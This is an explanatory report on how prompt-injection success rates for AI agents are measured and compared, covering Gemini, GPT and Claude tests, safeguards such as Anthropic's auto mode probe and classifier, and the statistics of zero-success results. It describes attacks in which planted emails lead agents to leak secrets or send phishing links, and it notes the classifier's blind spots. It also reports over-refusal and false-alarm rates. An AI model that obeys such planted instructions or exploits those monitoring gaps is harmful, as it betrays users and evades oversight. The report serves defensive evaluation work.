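*How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a Google test that measures how well a single injection works on many users. An agent that can read and send email receives an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the private information to the attacker instead of only writing the summary.

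The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google enforces this condition in its tests. For each kind of secret and each tool, the team creates 2,000 conversations, each with its own history and secret. Automated attackers use some of these to develop injections. The team then tests the finished injections on conversations that the attackers did not use, 500 in the tests of Gemini 2.0, and reports the success rate of the best injection.

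Each success rate is a share of conversations, all attacked with the same text. The best injection from the strongest of three automated attackers extracted the passport number from 99.8 percent of the unseen conversations with Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent of those with Gemini 2.5. When the attack used a calendar invitation instead of an email, the rates were 100 and 94.6 percent. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks through the email tool but had kept the calendar tool out of that training, which may explain why the improvement was much smaller for calendar attacks.

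These rates look much worse than the 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan's competition, but the tests used different versions of the model and measured success differently. Gray Swan averaged over every attempt, including thousands of failed drafts, whereas Google left out its attackers' failed drafts and counted only the best result. Google's figure is more relevant to the threat from a criminal who perfects one email and sends it to a million people, while Gray Swan's is a better guide to how many tries it takes to find an email that works.

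Google's method probably overstates the best injection's success rate, because the team selects that injection using the same conversations it uses to calculate the published rate. The bias should be small, since each attacker produced fewer than 20 injections. Using a third set of conversations only for the final measurement would remove it.

Shi and colleagues always assume that the agent retrieves the malicious content, and they test the model without the safeguards in Google's products. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, includes results from the same method, so those results should also be read as estimates of the middle factor.

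### How the content and the goal change the rate

An attacker who owns a web page controls all of its text, while one who posts a product review controls only a few lines. In AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92 percent of the time in the Slack environment, far above the overall average. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this was because attackers there controlled much of the text the tools returned. The environments also differed in their tasks and goals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attacker control.

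An injection's position also affects its success rate. In AgentDojo, injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with average success rates of up to 70 percent. A tester who always puts the injection at the end will therefore report a higher rate than one who varies the position. For the email assistant, the outsider controls all of one email but not its place among the 20 that the assistant reads for a morning summary.

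Longer secrets can be harder for attackers to steal. All three of Google's automated attackers had more trouble extracting password reset tokens, which averaged 65 characters, than passport or social security numbers of ten characters or fewer. Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent included the secret in a call to the right tool, and a long string gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

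Goals that require several actions are also harder. One AgentDojo goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the official success rate was zero, even though leaking the details alone would still harm the user.

Success rates can depend even more on whether the attacker wants only a false answer or a change in the user's accounts, but neither goal is always easier. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, adapted attacks changed an agent's answer much more often than they changed anything in an application. Chang and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o as an email agent. Their strongest attack made it give a fixed, irrelevant answer only 16 percent of the time, but made it send a phishing link to all the user's contacts 98 percent of the time. They note that GPT-4o readily carried out routine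 email tasks, and sending messages to contacts looks like one. A developer can't assume that a model that resists attacks seeking false answers will also resist attacks seeking harmful actions.

The user's request also affects the success rate. *AutoDojo* grouped banking tasks by how much they left the agent to decide. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without defences, attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time on the most open-ended tasks, 23.2 percent on the middle group and 13.9 percent on tasks that specified everything. The groups were small, but the same pattern appeared in the other environments and with several defences. An employee who tells the assistant to deal with whatever came in overnight is therefore probably at greater risk than one who asks it to send a particular file to a particular colleague.

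## Comparing direct and indirect injection

In August 2026, OpenAI added two success rates for its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to the GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives them as about 0.05 percent for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77 percent for indirect ones. Tabbit's summary of the card, *openai system card safety and agent boundaries*, puts the direct rate at 0.051 percent, which would make the indirect rate about 74 times as high. That ratio alone does not show that planted emails are 74 times as dangerous as hostile users.

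### How OpenAI calculated the rates

The two rates have more in common than most such pairs. Both measure GPT-Red's attacks against the same model, and GPT-Red controlled only one message in each final attack. Both are also attempt-level rates, because OpenAI divided the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the model.

The direct test used an updated set of "instruction hierarchy" tasks, in which a user's message conflicts with higher-priority messages, while the indirect test used scenarios similar to those in Gray Swan's competition.

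OpenAI ran the same kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra but reported how often the model resisted attacks instead of how often attacks succeeded. Astra resisted 99.99 percent of attacks on the instruction hierarchy test and 99.79 percent on the indirect injection test, where the earlier figure was 96.23 percent. The attack success rates are therefore 0.01 and 0.21 percent, which makes the indirect rate about 21 times as high, though because of rounding the true ratio could be anywhere from 14 to 43.

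The ratio of indirect to direct injection success rates is a poor measure of danger because it can grow when a model becomes safer. From Sol to Astra, the indirect rate fell by a factor of about 18 and the direct rate by a factor of about five, so the ratio shrank. If OpenAI had improved only Astra's resistance to direct attacks, the ratio would have grown.

### What else differs besides the channel

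The ratio depends heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card also reports results for known attacks planted in tool outputs. Sol scored 1.000 on one set, called Connectors, and 0.910 on another, for search and function calling. The indirect attack success rate was therefore about zero, 3.77 percent or 9 percent, depending on the test. Direct rates may vary too. Wallace and colleagues classify attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning as direct injection, and put their success rate against Sol at below 10 percent. If that rate is even a few percent, someone comparing it with the Connectors result would conclude that direct injection was the greater problem.

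The tasks also differ. An agent with tools may have to read a long web page and take several actions, while a chat model may only have to follow a rule in its system message. The higher success rate for indirect injection could partly reflect harder tasks, regardless of who wrote the attack.

Grading could make the ratio too high or too low. OpenAI revised the grading of its direct test to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit, but mentions no such revision for the indirect test. If the indirect grader counted 1 percent of failed attacks as successes, it would add about one percentage point to the indirect success rate. But most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition counted an attack only if the agent concealed it from the user. If OpenAI kept that condition, its 3.77 percent rate leaves out attacks that worked but were revealed in the agent's reply.

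OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which may have prepared the model better for one kind of injection than the other. GPT-Red may also be better at one kind. An attacker with different methods could find a much larger or smaller gap between the two rates.

Even a perfectly measured ratio wouldn't measure how often people attack or how much harm each success does. Suppose that in a year employees send the email assistant 7,400 messages that try to override its instructions, and it reads 100 emails planted by outsiders. At Sol's rates, each group would succeed about four times. If the employees got help with private errands and the outsiders got sales figures, the planted emails would do far more harm. At a shop whose customers could talk its assistant into unauthorised refunds, the direct attacks might do more harm.

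### Who suffers when an attack succeeds

A user who jailbreaks a model knowingly attacks the developer's policy, and the developer can warn that user or close the account. In direct injection, the user breaks the operator's rules, often using access they already had. For example, an employee who persuades the email assistant to search the inbox for a private purpose could have searched it by hand.

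An indirect attacker gains access that belongs to someone else. For example, an outsider who plants an email cannot open an employee's inbox directly but can exploit the assistant's access to it. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this as a change in the user's role, from attacker in direct delivery to target in indirect delivery. Warning or banning the employee, who did nothing wrong, would not stop the next attack.

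One planted document can also harm many users, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that an attacker can plant it long before anyone asks the question that retrieves it. A defence that inspects only users' messages would miss the document.

Equal success rates don't imply equal risk. Suppose jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in emails both succeed 1 percent of the time. A successful jailbreak might give a fraudster a letter he could have written himself, while a successful email attack might expose a company's accounts. But a jailbreak that gave real help with a biological weapon could be worse than thousands of leaked inboxes. A developer should state what counts as a success in each test, who could be harmed and how serious the harm could be.

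### A matched comparison

To find out how much the channel matters, a tester has to change the channel and keep everything else the same. For the email assistant, this could work as follows:

1. Choose goals that neither the user nor an outsider may authorise. For example, the company's standing instructions could forbid sending confidential files to outside addresses.
2. Write each attack text once. In the direct version, the text goes in the employee's message, next to a request for a summary of the inbox. In the indirect version, the employee sends only the request, and the same text goes in an email. A harmless email of the same length takes its place in the direct version.
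3. Run both versions the same number of times, with the same model, settings, tools and safeguards.
4. Have one judge apply the same criterion to both versions without knowing which is which.
5. Calculate the difference for each scenario, then average the differences.

With n attempts per version, the calculation for each scenario is:

paired difference = (indirect successes ÷ n) − (direct successes ÷ n)

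The table shows invented results for four scenarios with 100 attempts per version.

| Attacker's goal | Direct | Indirect | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send sales figures to an outside address | 1% | 7% | +6 points |
| Forward a password reset message | 0% | 4% | +4 points |
| Delete a board meeting | 1% | 4% | +3 points |
| Reveal the standing instructions | 6% | 1% | −5 points |
| Average | 2% | 4% | +2 points |

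Both versions of a scenario share the same goal, so differences in difficulty between scenarios can't create a gap between the direct and indirect success rates. The differences within each scenario also show patterns that the average hides. Here, the indirect rate is twice the direct rate overall, but a company concerned mainly about its system prompt should worry more about direct injection by its own users.

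Attack text refined to work in an email may fail in a chat message, so the tester could have attackers develop half the texts in one channel and half in the other, then run every text in both. A separate test could give an adaptive attacker the same number of attempts in each channel and let it write different texts for each. That would compare the best attacks the attacker can find in each channel, which matters to a deployer, but would no longer isolate the effect of the channel.

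### The authority of a user's message

Users, unlike strangers, are entitled to give an assistant instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) does not count direct user instructions as indirect injection because they supply the context of the task. If an employee asks the assistant to send a file to the company's accountant, it should normally comply, but the same request in a stranger's email may be an attack. A test that gave the two messages equal authority would remove the distinction it is meant to study.

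Restricting the matched test to goals forbidden to everyone avoids cases where the model should obey the user, but it also excludes many realistic indirect attacks. For example, a stranger's instruction to forward an ordinary document is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it, so it has no equivalent direct attack.

The difference in authority between users and third parties also affects how to interpret the result. A somewhat higher success rate for direct injection may be a side effect of training the model to be helpful to its user. A higher rate for indirect injection is harder to excuse, because the model complied more often with the same forbidden request when it came from a third party.

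Authority can vary within the indirect channel too. *The Devil is in the Context* compares the same instruction in an email from an outsider and in one from an attacker inside the organisation. Testers should also keep the apparent sender the same across scenarios, or report results for each kind of sender.

### Studies that keep the text the same

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) moved identical, harmless text between channels. They tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as different places to save the same file. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. They varied where each instruction appeared and whether it came from the operator, the user, a tool or a saved note. When a user's instruction conflicted with a tool's, gpt-oss-120b followed the user in 69 percent of the replies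 that obeyed one of them, while Qwen3-14B, with thinking off, did so in 53 percent.

Order had a large effect as well. When user, tool and memory instructions conflicted and were tested in both orders, the Qwen 3 models followed the later one 69 to 89 percent of the time. Within a single message, every model usually followed the first of two conflicting lines. An email normally enters the model's context after the user's request, so a tester who ignores position could mistake an effect of order for an effect of the channel. To separate them, the tester could also run versions in which the user's message containing the attack comes after the email.

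Tool results also tend to look more structured than users' messages. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes an experiment that controlled for this by putting the same hint about a preferred answer in a tool result and in a user message formatted to look like retrieved data. Models adopted the preference without mentioning it in their reasoning more often when the hint was in the tool result, by 3.6 to 22.9 percentage points, and the gap was statistically clear on 14 of 15 models. If attacks behave similarly, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could miss more indirect injections than direct ones.

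An agent may also treat text differently if it chose to fetch it. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini on 500 questions. The model scored 39.2 percent when given a useful passage in a user message and 40.0 percent when given it as a tool result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It scored 43.0 percent when it issued the reading action itself. A matched injection test should therefore have the agent open an email in both versions, as in the design above.

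None of these experiments measures an attack success rate, since a model may treat a file location or a useful passage quite differently from a request to steal data. But they show that testers can keep the text fixed and still find large differences between models.

### Two attack studies with opposite results

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested 12 models as agents with working tools and found that direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones. Indirect attacks led to unsafe outcomes in an average of 9 percent of tests, compared with about 35 percent for the basic direct attacks. Rates for the basic direct attacks ranged from 21.7 percent for GPT-5.4 to 50.0 percent for GLM-4.7-Flash.

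This comparison wasn't matched either, because Li and colleagues used 46 direct tasks and 181 indirect ones with different goals. More than three quarters of the direct tasks were harmful requests, either undisguised or with a made-up justification. The direct tasks mainly tested whether an agent would refuse its own user, while OpenAI's direct test concerned attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

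The indirect attacks used three published templates. The average unsafe outcome rate was about 5 percent with each of two templates and 17.5 percent with the third, which presents the instruction as important. With the third template, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an unsafe outcome in 39.2 percent of indirect tests, compared with 23.9 percent of direct tests, although direct tests had the higher rate on average.

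*AgentCanary* also gives overall scores, which are even less comparable across channels. For indirect attacks, 20 percent of the score depends on completing the user's legitimate task. Scores for direct attacks have no such component, because the user's request is itself the attack. But Li and colleagues also classify every task by entry point and potential harm, so testers could remove one of the differences by comparing direct and indirect attacks that aim at the same kind of harm.

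An earlier competition produced the opposite order. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The table gives average success rates for the three kinds of violation tested in both channels, with ratios added.

| Violation | Direct | Indirect | Indirect ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | 7.8% | 29.8% | 3.8 |
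| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 3.3 |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 8.8 |

Across all categories, the success rates were 5.7 percent for direct attacks and 27.1 percent for indirect attacks. The direct figure includes a fourth category, conflicting objectives, that had no indirect attacks. A simple average of the three shared categories gives 5.6 and 27.5 percent, so the extra category explains almost none of the gap. Differences between the scenarios within each category could explain some of it, as could differences between the attacks, which participants wrote themselves for each scenario.

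### When the two rates can share a table

Direct and indirect rates can appear in the same table if they come from the same model, scenarios, attack texts, number of attempts and judge. The table should show the paired differences and who would be harmed in each case. Rates that aren't matched this way need separate tables, each with its own threat model and success criterion.

OpenAI's figures for direct and indirect injection belong in separate tables. Sol's 3.77 percent and Astra's 0.21 percent show progress on indirect injection, and Sol's 0.051 percent and Astra's 0.01 percent show progress on direct injection. The gap between Sol's 3.77 and 0.051 percent reflects both the channel and all the other differences between the tests.

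Developers also shouldn't merge the two into a single prompt injection rate. The 2025 competition's combined rate was 12.7 percent, which implies that direct attacks had about two thirds of the weight. The same results would give 16.4 percent with equal weights and 7.8 percent with nine direct attacks for every indirect one.

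## Bare models, safeguards and product settings

A firm that wants an email assistant can buy a finished product from a model's developer or build its own using the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to the model and receive its replies. The same prompt-injection email could work often against the firm's own assistant and almost never against the product, even though both run on the same model.

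### Three things a rate can describe

An attack success rate can describe any of three systems:

- The bare model has nothing around it to inspect inputs or block actions. Its rate shows how much resistance comes from training. Researchers who compare successive models need this figure, and so do companies that build on the API without safeguards of their own.
- The model with safeguards is the bare model plus a particular set of protections. Its rate shows how many attacks get past the combination, which matters to the engineers who maintain the protections and to regulators.
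- The product is what users actually get, including its default settings, its standing instructions and any step at which a person must approve an action. Deployers and users need this rate, because it describes the risk they run.

A developer can test a model with safeguards that many users have not switched on, so an attack success rate measured "with safeguards" does not always apply to the product as people use it.

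Standing instructions in a system message can by themselves change a model's test results. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on single requests that suggested a risk of an eating disorder. Through the API, with no system message, 3.11 percent of replies fell short of harmless. On claude.ai, the company's chat service, a system message with safety instructions cut that to 0.33 percent. The instructions did not help in simulated conversations that built up to election manipulation, where Opus 5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time in both settings.

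### The browser table for Opus 5

Anthropic's browser test has 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, or 1,290 attempts per model and setting. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, first without safeguards and then with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards.

| Model | Successful attempts, bare | Scenarios broken, bare | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
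|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 4.30% | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.8% | 60 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| Mythos 5, with thinking | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |

The 3.70 percent rate for Opus 5 with thinking represents about 48 successes in 11 scenarios, so an attack that worked at all tended to work several times in ten. The 0.08 percent rate for Opus 4.8 with auto mode represents a single success.

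Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both have an attack success rate of zero with auto mode, but the bare rate for Mythos 5 is 32 times that for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resisted nearly all the attacks without safeguards, while Mythos 5 depended on them. If one attack in ten got past auto mode, and those attacks were as likely as the rest to work on the bare models, the success rate would be about 3 percent against Mythos 5 and 0.09 percent against Sonnet 5.

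The zeros also depend on which attacks Anthropic used. According to Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, red teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and the company then tried them on other models. Opus 4.8 has the same bare rates in the May and July cards, so the attacks are probably the same. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who practises against auto mode itself, even apart from the uncertainty that any zero leaves.

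Anthropic notes that Cowork never runs "without safeguards". Users who have not turned on auto mode still get probes, which are detectors that inspect tool results. Anthropic left this probes-only setting out of the table to compare the raw model with its safest configuration, so the table has no rate for Cowork users without auto mode. For Opus 5 with thinking, that rate is presumably between zero and 3.70 percent.

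### How auto mode works

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve commands and file changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and that Anthropic worried they had stopped reading them. Auto mode hands most approvals to software with two layers.

A probe scans tool results, such as web pages and files, before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to the user's request.

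A classifier, itself a language model, checks the agent's actions before they run, except low-risk ones such as reading a file. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and decides whether to block them. A blocked agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it must stop and ask the user.

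The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so a planted email can't be used to persuade it. If an employee asks for a summary and the assistant tries to send the sales figures to an outside address, the classifier can detect the mismatch without the email. But Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the employee had asked the assistant to send the figures to the accountant, and the planted email gave a false address for the accountant, the classifier might not detect the attack.

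In tests on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7 percent. If it had missed the same share of the roughly 406 attacks that worked on the bare Opus 4.8 in the browser test, about 23 would have got through, but only one did. The probe may have stopped most of the others, though the two tests also used different products and attacks.

Human approval, the safeguard that auto mode replaces, may be much weaker than auto mode's classifier. The website Hyrax describes a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937. People blocked about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that auto mode became Claude Code's default in August 2026 but stayed optional for enterprise and API customers, so users of the same product can face different risks.

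### Two safeguarded rates for Opus 4.8

Anthropic's May card for Opus 4.8 gives a browser attack success rate of 0.5 percent with thinking and safeguards, with five scenarios broken. The July card for Opus 5 gives Opus 4.8 a rate of 0.08 percent with one scenario broken, also with safeguards. The June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists two sets of safeguards side by side, which explains the difference.

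| Model, with thinking | Bare | Safeguards then in use | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 24.7% | 1.16% |

Anthropic developed the updated set of safeguards because the existing one let through 6.5 percent of attempts on Mythos 5. When it published the June card, it had not yet deployed the updated set across its products. Opus 4.8 users still had the existing set, which let through 0.5 percent of attempts on that model, compared with 0.08 percent for the updated set Anthropic planned to give them.

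The label on Opus 4.8's 0.08 percent figure then changed twice. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card printed it under "with safeguards", with a footnote identifying them as the updated safeguards, and the Opus 5 card printed it under "with auto mode". Someone who compared the "with safeguards" columns in the Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 cards and missed the footnote would think that Opus 4.8 had become about six times as resistant, although the model had not changed.

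When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it published browser prompt-injection success rates of 8.0 percent for the bare model, 7.6 percent with its old safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. If it had published only a rate "with safeguards", that could have been 7.6 percent, barely below the bare model's rate, or 1.4 percent, a reduction of more than 80 percent.

Even one version of a safeguard can catch different shares of attacks in different settings. In the May card, safeguards cut Opus 4.8's attempt-level attack success rate, with thinking, by 98 percent in the browser, 70 percent in coding and 28 percent in computer use. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced the computer-use success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6 percent to only 57.1 percent.

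The effect of safeguards also varies between models. In the browser, the safeguards in use in June cut the rate by 98 percent for Opus 4.8 but by 78 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic trains its probes on a model's internal activity, which may be why they work better with some models than others. A developer should publish the version and date of the safeguards with each rate, and should not assume the same safeguards will work as well on a new model.

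### Thinking on or off

Customers can usually change a model's thinking setting, which has no consistent effect on resistance to attacks. The table gives attack success rates per attempt, without safeguards.

| Model and surface | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 6.21% | 7.14% |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 1.01% | 0.93% |
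| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.29% | 0.31% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 6.04% | 2.25% |

Thinking nearly doubled the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in the browser but cut it by more than half in coding. The cause is unclear, and it may not be the difference in surface, because the browser attacks came from people and the coding attacks came from an automated attacker. Other models don't show the same pattern. For Sonnet 5, thinking made little difference in the browser or in coding but reduced the computer-use rate by almost two thirds.

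Testing Opus 4.8 only with thinking would make it look weak in the browser and comparatively strong in coding, while testing it only without thinking would give almost the same rate for both. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing results for both settings, as Anthropic does for most of its models, and saying which setting their product uses by default.

### Which figure belongs in the headline

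VentureBeat opened an article on Opus 4.8 with the 31.5 percent figure. Two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* led with the zero percent figure. Opus 5 is the more resistant model, but much of the contrast arises because the articles quoted different columns. If each had used the other column, VentureBeat would have led with 0.5 percent and The Decoder with 3.70 percent.

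The case for reporting the safeguarded figure is that it describes what users face. Nobody used the bare Opus 4.8 model in Cowork, so its 31.5 percent rate overstates users' exposure to these attacks roughly sixtyfold. VentureBeat also reported the safeguarded rate of 0.5 percent, and credited Anthropic with publishing a bare rate when other developers had released nothing comparable.

Reporting the bare model's attack success rate is useful to customers who build on the API. VentureBeat warns that the API version lacks the safeguards behind the 0.5 percent figure, and advises buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to them. The bare figure also indicates how often attacks would succeed if an attacker learned to evade the safeguards, as Nasr and colleagues did with published filters.

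Anthropic treats its bare-model results as a lower limit on how well its deployed systems resist attack. This limit does not apply to systems that customers build, because a customer's instructions and tools could make the model easier to hijack than it was in Anthropic's tests.

A product launch can fairly headline the attack success rate measured with safeguards on, if the bare model's rate appears next to it. Documentation for a model sold through the API should give the bare model's rate first, because many buyers will get only the bare model.

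### What safeguards cost

As the test of the PIGuard filter showed, a safeguard that stops attacks can also block legitimate work. Anthropic measured such false alarms by running Claude Code's classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions. Adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4 percent, but the classifier then missed 5.7 percent of synthetic attempts to leak data, up from 1.8 percent.

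Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4 percent chance of being blocked, an agent that takes 200 of them has a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic says that the agent usually only has to retry after a false alarm, since it can look for another way to proceed.

The Opus 5 card gives no false-positive rate next to its browser results, so readers cannot tell whether auto mode's zero attack success rates came with more interruptions. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 in coding with safeguards and thinking, with an attack success rate of 2.09 percent compared with 0.43 percent. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 better balances resistance and false positives, but gives no false-positive rate to support this.

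A model's own caution can lead it to refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic tests for this with 61 coding requests that are harmless or have both good and bad uses, and runs each ten times without extra safeguards. Sonnet 5 helped with 91.55 percent of them, compared with 97.33 percent for Sonnet 4.6, but it refused 92.37 percent of malicious requests, compared with 76.60 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 later helped with 99.82 percent of legitimate requests, but Anthropic had updated the evaluation by then. Opus 4.8's score rose from 94.84 to 99.82 percent between the Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 system cards, so comparing those two models is less reliable.

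Safeguards can also make an agent fail at its task. Anthropic explains in its launch notes for Opus 5.5 that some benchmark runs had no fallback model to take over when a safeguard intervened, so each intervention counted as a failure. It says this made the score lower than it would be in practice, but doesn't say by how much. Running the same tasks with safeguards on and off would show the size of the effect.

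Anthropic publishes some evidence on all three drawbacks, but in separate documents and for different products. VentureBeat's comparison of what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose about prompt injection has no row for false alarms or lost work, so it doesn't show what the other three companies report about them. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's safeguards together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6 to 1.75 percent, but not how many user tasks the agent still completed.

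## Small samples, zero results and error margins

With auto mode on, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. But a system that fails in 1 percent of such scenarios would still have a 27 percent chance of passing all 129. An observed rate of zero is therefore compatible with a range of true rates, and that range is wider when there are fewer independent tests.

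### Intervals for rates near zero

A confidence interval expresses this range. If testers repeated a test many times, a sound method for calculating 95 percent intervals would capture the true rate in about 95 percent of the repeats. The textbook formula is:

interval = rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of independent attempts. For the email assistant, 10 successes in 500 attempts give an interval from 0.8 to 3.2 percent.

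The formula is unreliable when the measured success rate is near zero. After a test with no successes, it gives a margin of zero, as if the tester had proved that attacks never work. If the true rate is 1 percent and the tester makes 100 attempts, there is a 37 percent chance that none succeeds, and the interval then excludes the true rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the formula for large samples. With 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the results were much worse near zero.

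Two other methods avoid the problem. The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, keeps every candidate rate under which a result as low as the observed one, and a result as high, each have a probability of at least 2.5 percent. The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate p that satisfies:

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin isn't zero when the observed rate is zero, because the square root contains the candidate rate instead of the observed one. For the email assistant, the Wilson interval runs from 1.1 to 3.6 percent. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. A developer making a safety claim may still choose the exact interval because it is more conservative.

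### The rule of three

When no attack succeeds, the upper limit is easy to derive. If attacks succeed with probability p, all of n independent tests fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For the 129 browser scenarios, it gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 129, or about 2.3 percent. Anthropic's result of zero is therefore consistent with an attacker succeeding within ten attempts in up to one scenario in 43.

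This is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided exact interval splits that risk between the two sides and has an upper end of 2.8 percent, so developers should state which kind of limit they report.

### Why 1,290 attempts are not 1,290 tests

Anthropic made ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios, and 3 ÷ 1,290 gives a much lower limit of 0.23 percent. That calculation is valid only if a second attempt at a scenario provides as much new information as an attempt at a different one. Suppose instead that attacks always work in 1 percent of all possible scenarios and never in the rest. The true success rate per attempt is then 1 percent, over four times the calculated limit, yet a test of 129 scenarios would still record no successes 27 percent of the time, whether each scenario was attempted once or ten times.

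Statisticians describe the similarity of attempts within a scenario with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two attempts at the same scenario are no more alike than two attempts at different scenarios, and 1 if all attempts at a scenario have the same result. With m attempts per scenario, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

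With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,290 attempts then carry about as much information as 349 independent attempts (1,290 ÷ 3.7).

| Similarity of attempts within a scenario | Equivalent independent tests | Upper limit on the attempt-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0) | 1,290 | 0.23% |
| Moderate (ρ = 0.3) | 349 | 0.86% |
| Complete (ρ = 1) | 129 | 2.3% |

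The middle limit is approximate because the design effect describes variance, not the probability of seeing no successes. The last limit is the safest to quote because it needs no estimate of ρ. It also holds for the attempt-level rate, because the share of successful attempts can't exceed the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt would succeed.

A test with no successes gives no information about ρ, so the developer has to estimate it from other results. Without safeguards, about 48 browser attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking, in 11 scenarios, which implies a ρ of at least 0.35. A value of 0.3 is therefore realistic for these scenarios, although auto mode could change ρ.

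Scenarios can also resemble one another. AgentDojo has about 23 test cases for each attacker's goal. If the correlation (ρ) between results for cases with the same goal were 0.3, its 629 cases would provide about as much information as 82 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended that testers calculate error margins by group when questions share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of ignoring these groups, using school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary confidence intervals, which ignore the groups, stayed about the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99 to 51 percent.

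Qiu then estimated ρ from separate questions and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. This brought the share of intervals containing the true score back to between 93 and 98 percent. Estimating the spread by resampling whole templates from the test itself achieved only 85 percent with ten templates. On a set of software tasks drawn from a single code repository, the equivalent method's intervals never contained the true score, because there were no other repositories to compare. These tests measured ability, not resistance to attack, but the same arithmetic applies to attack tests, many of which have few scenarios.

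### One broken scenario out of 14

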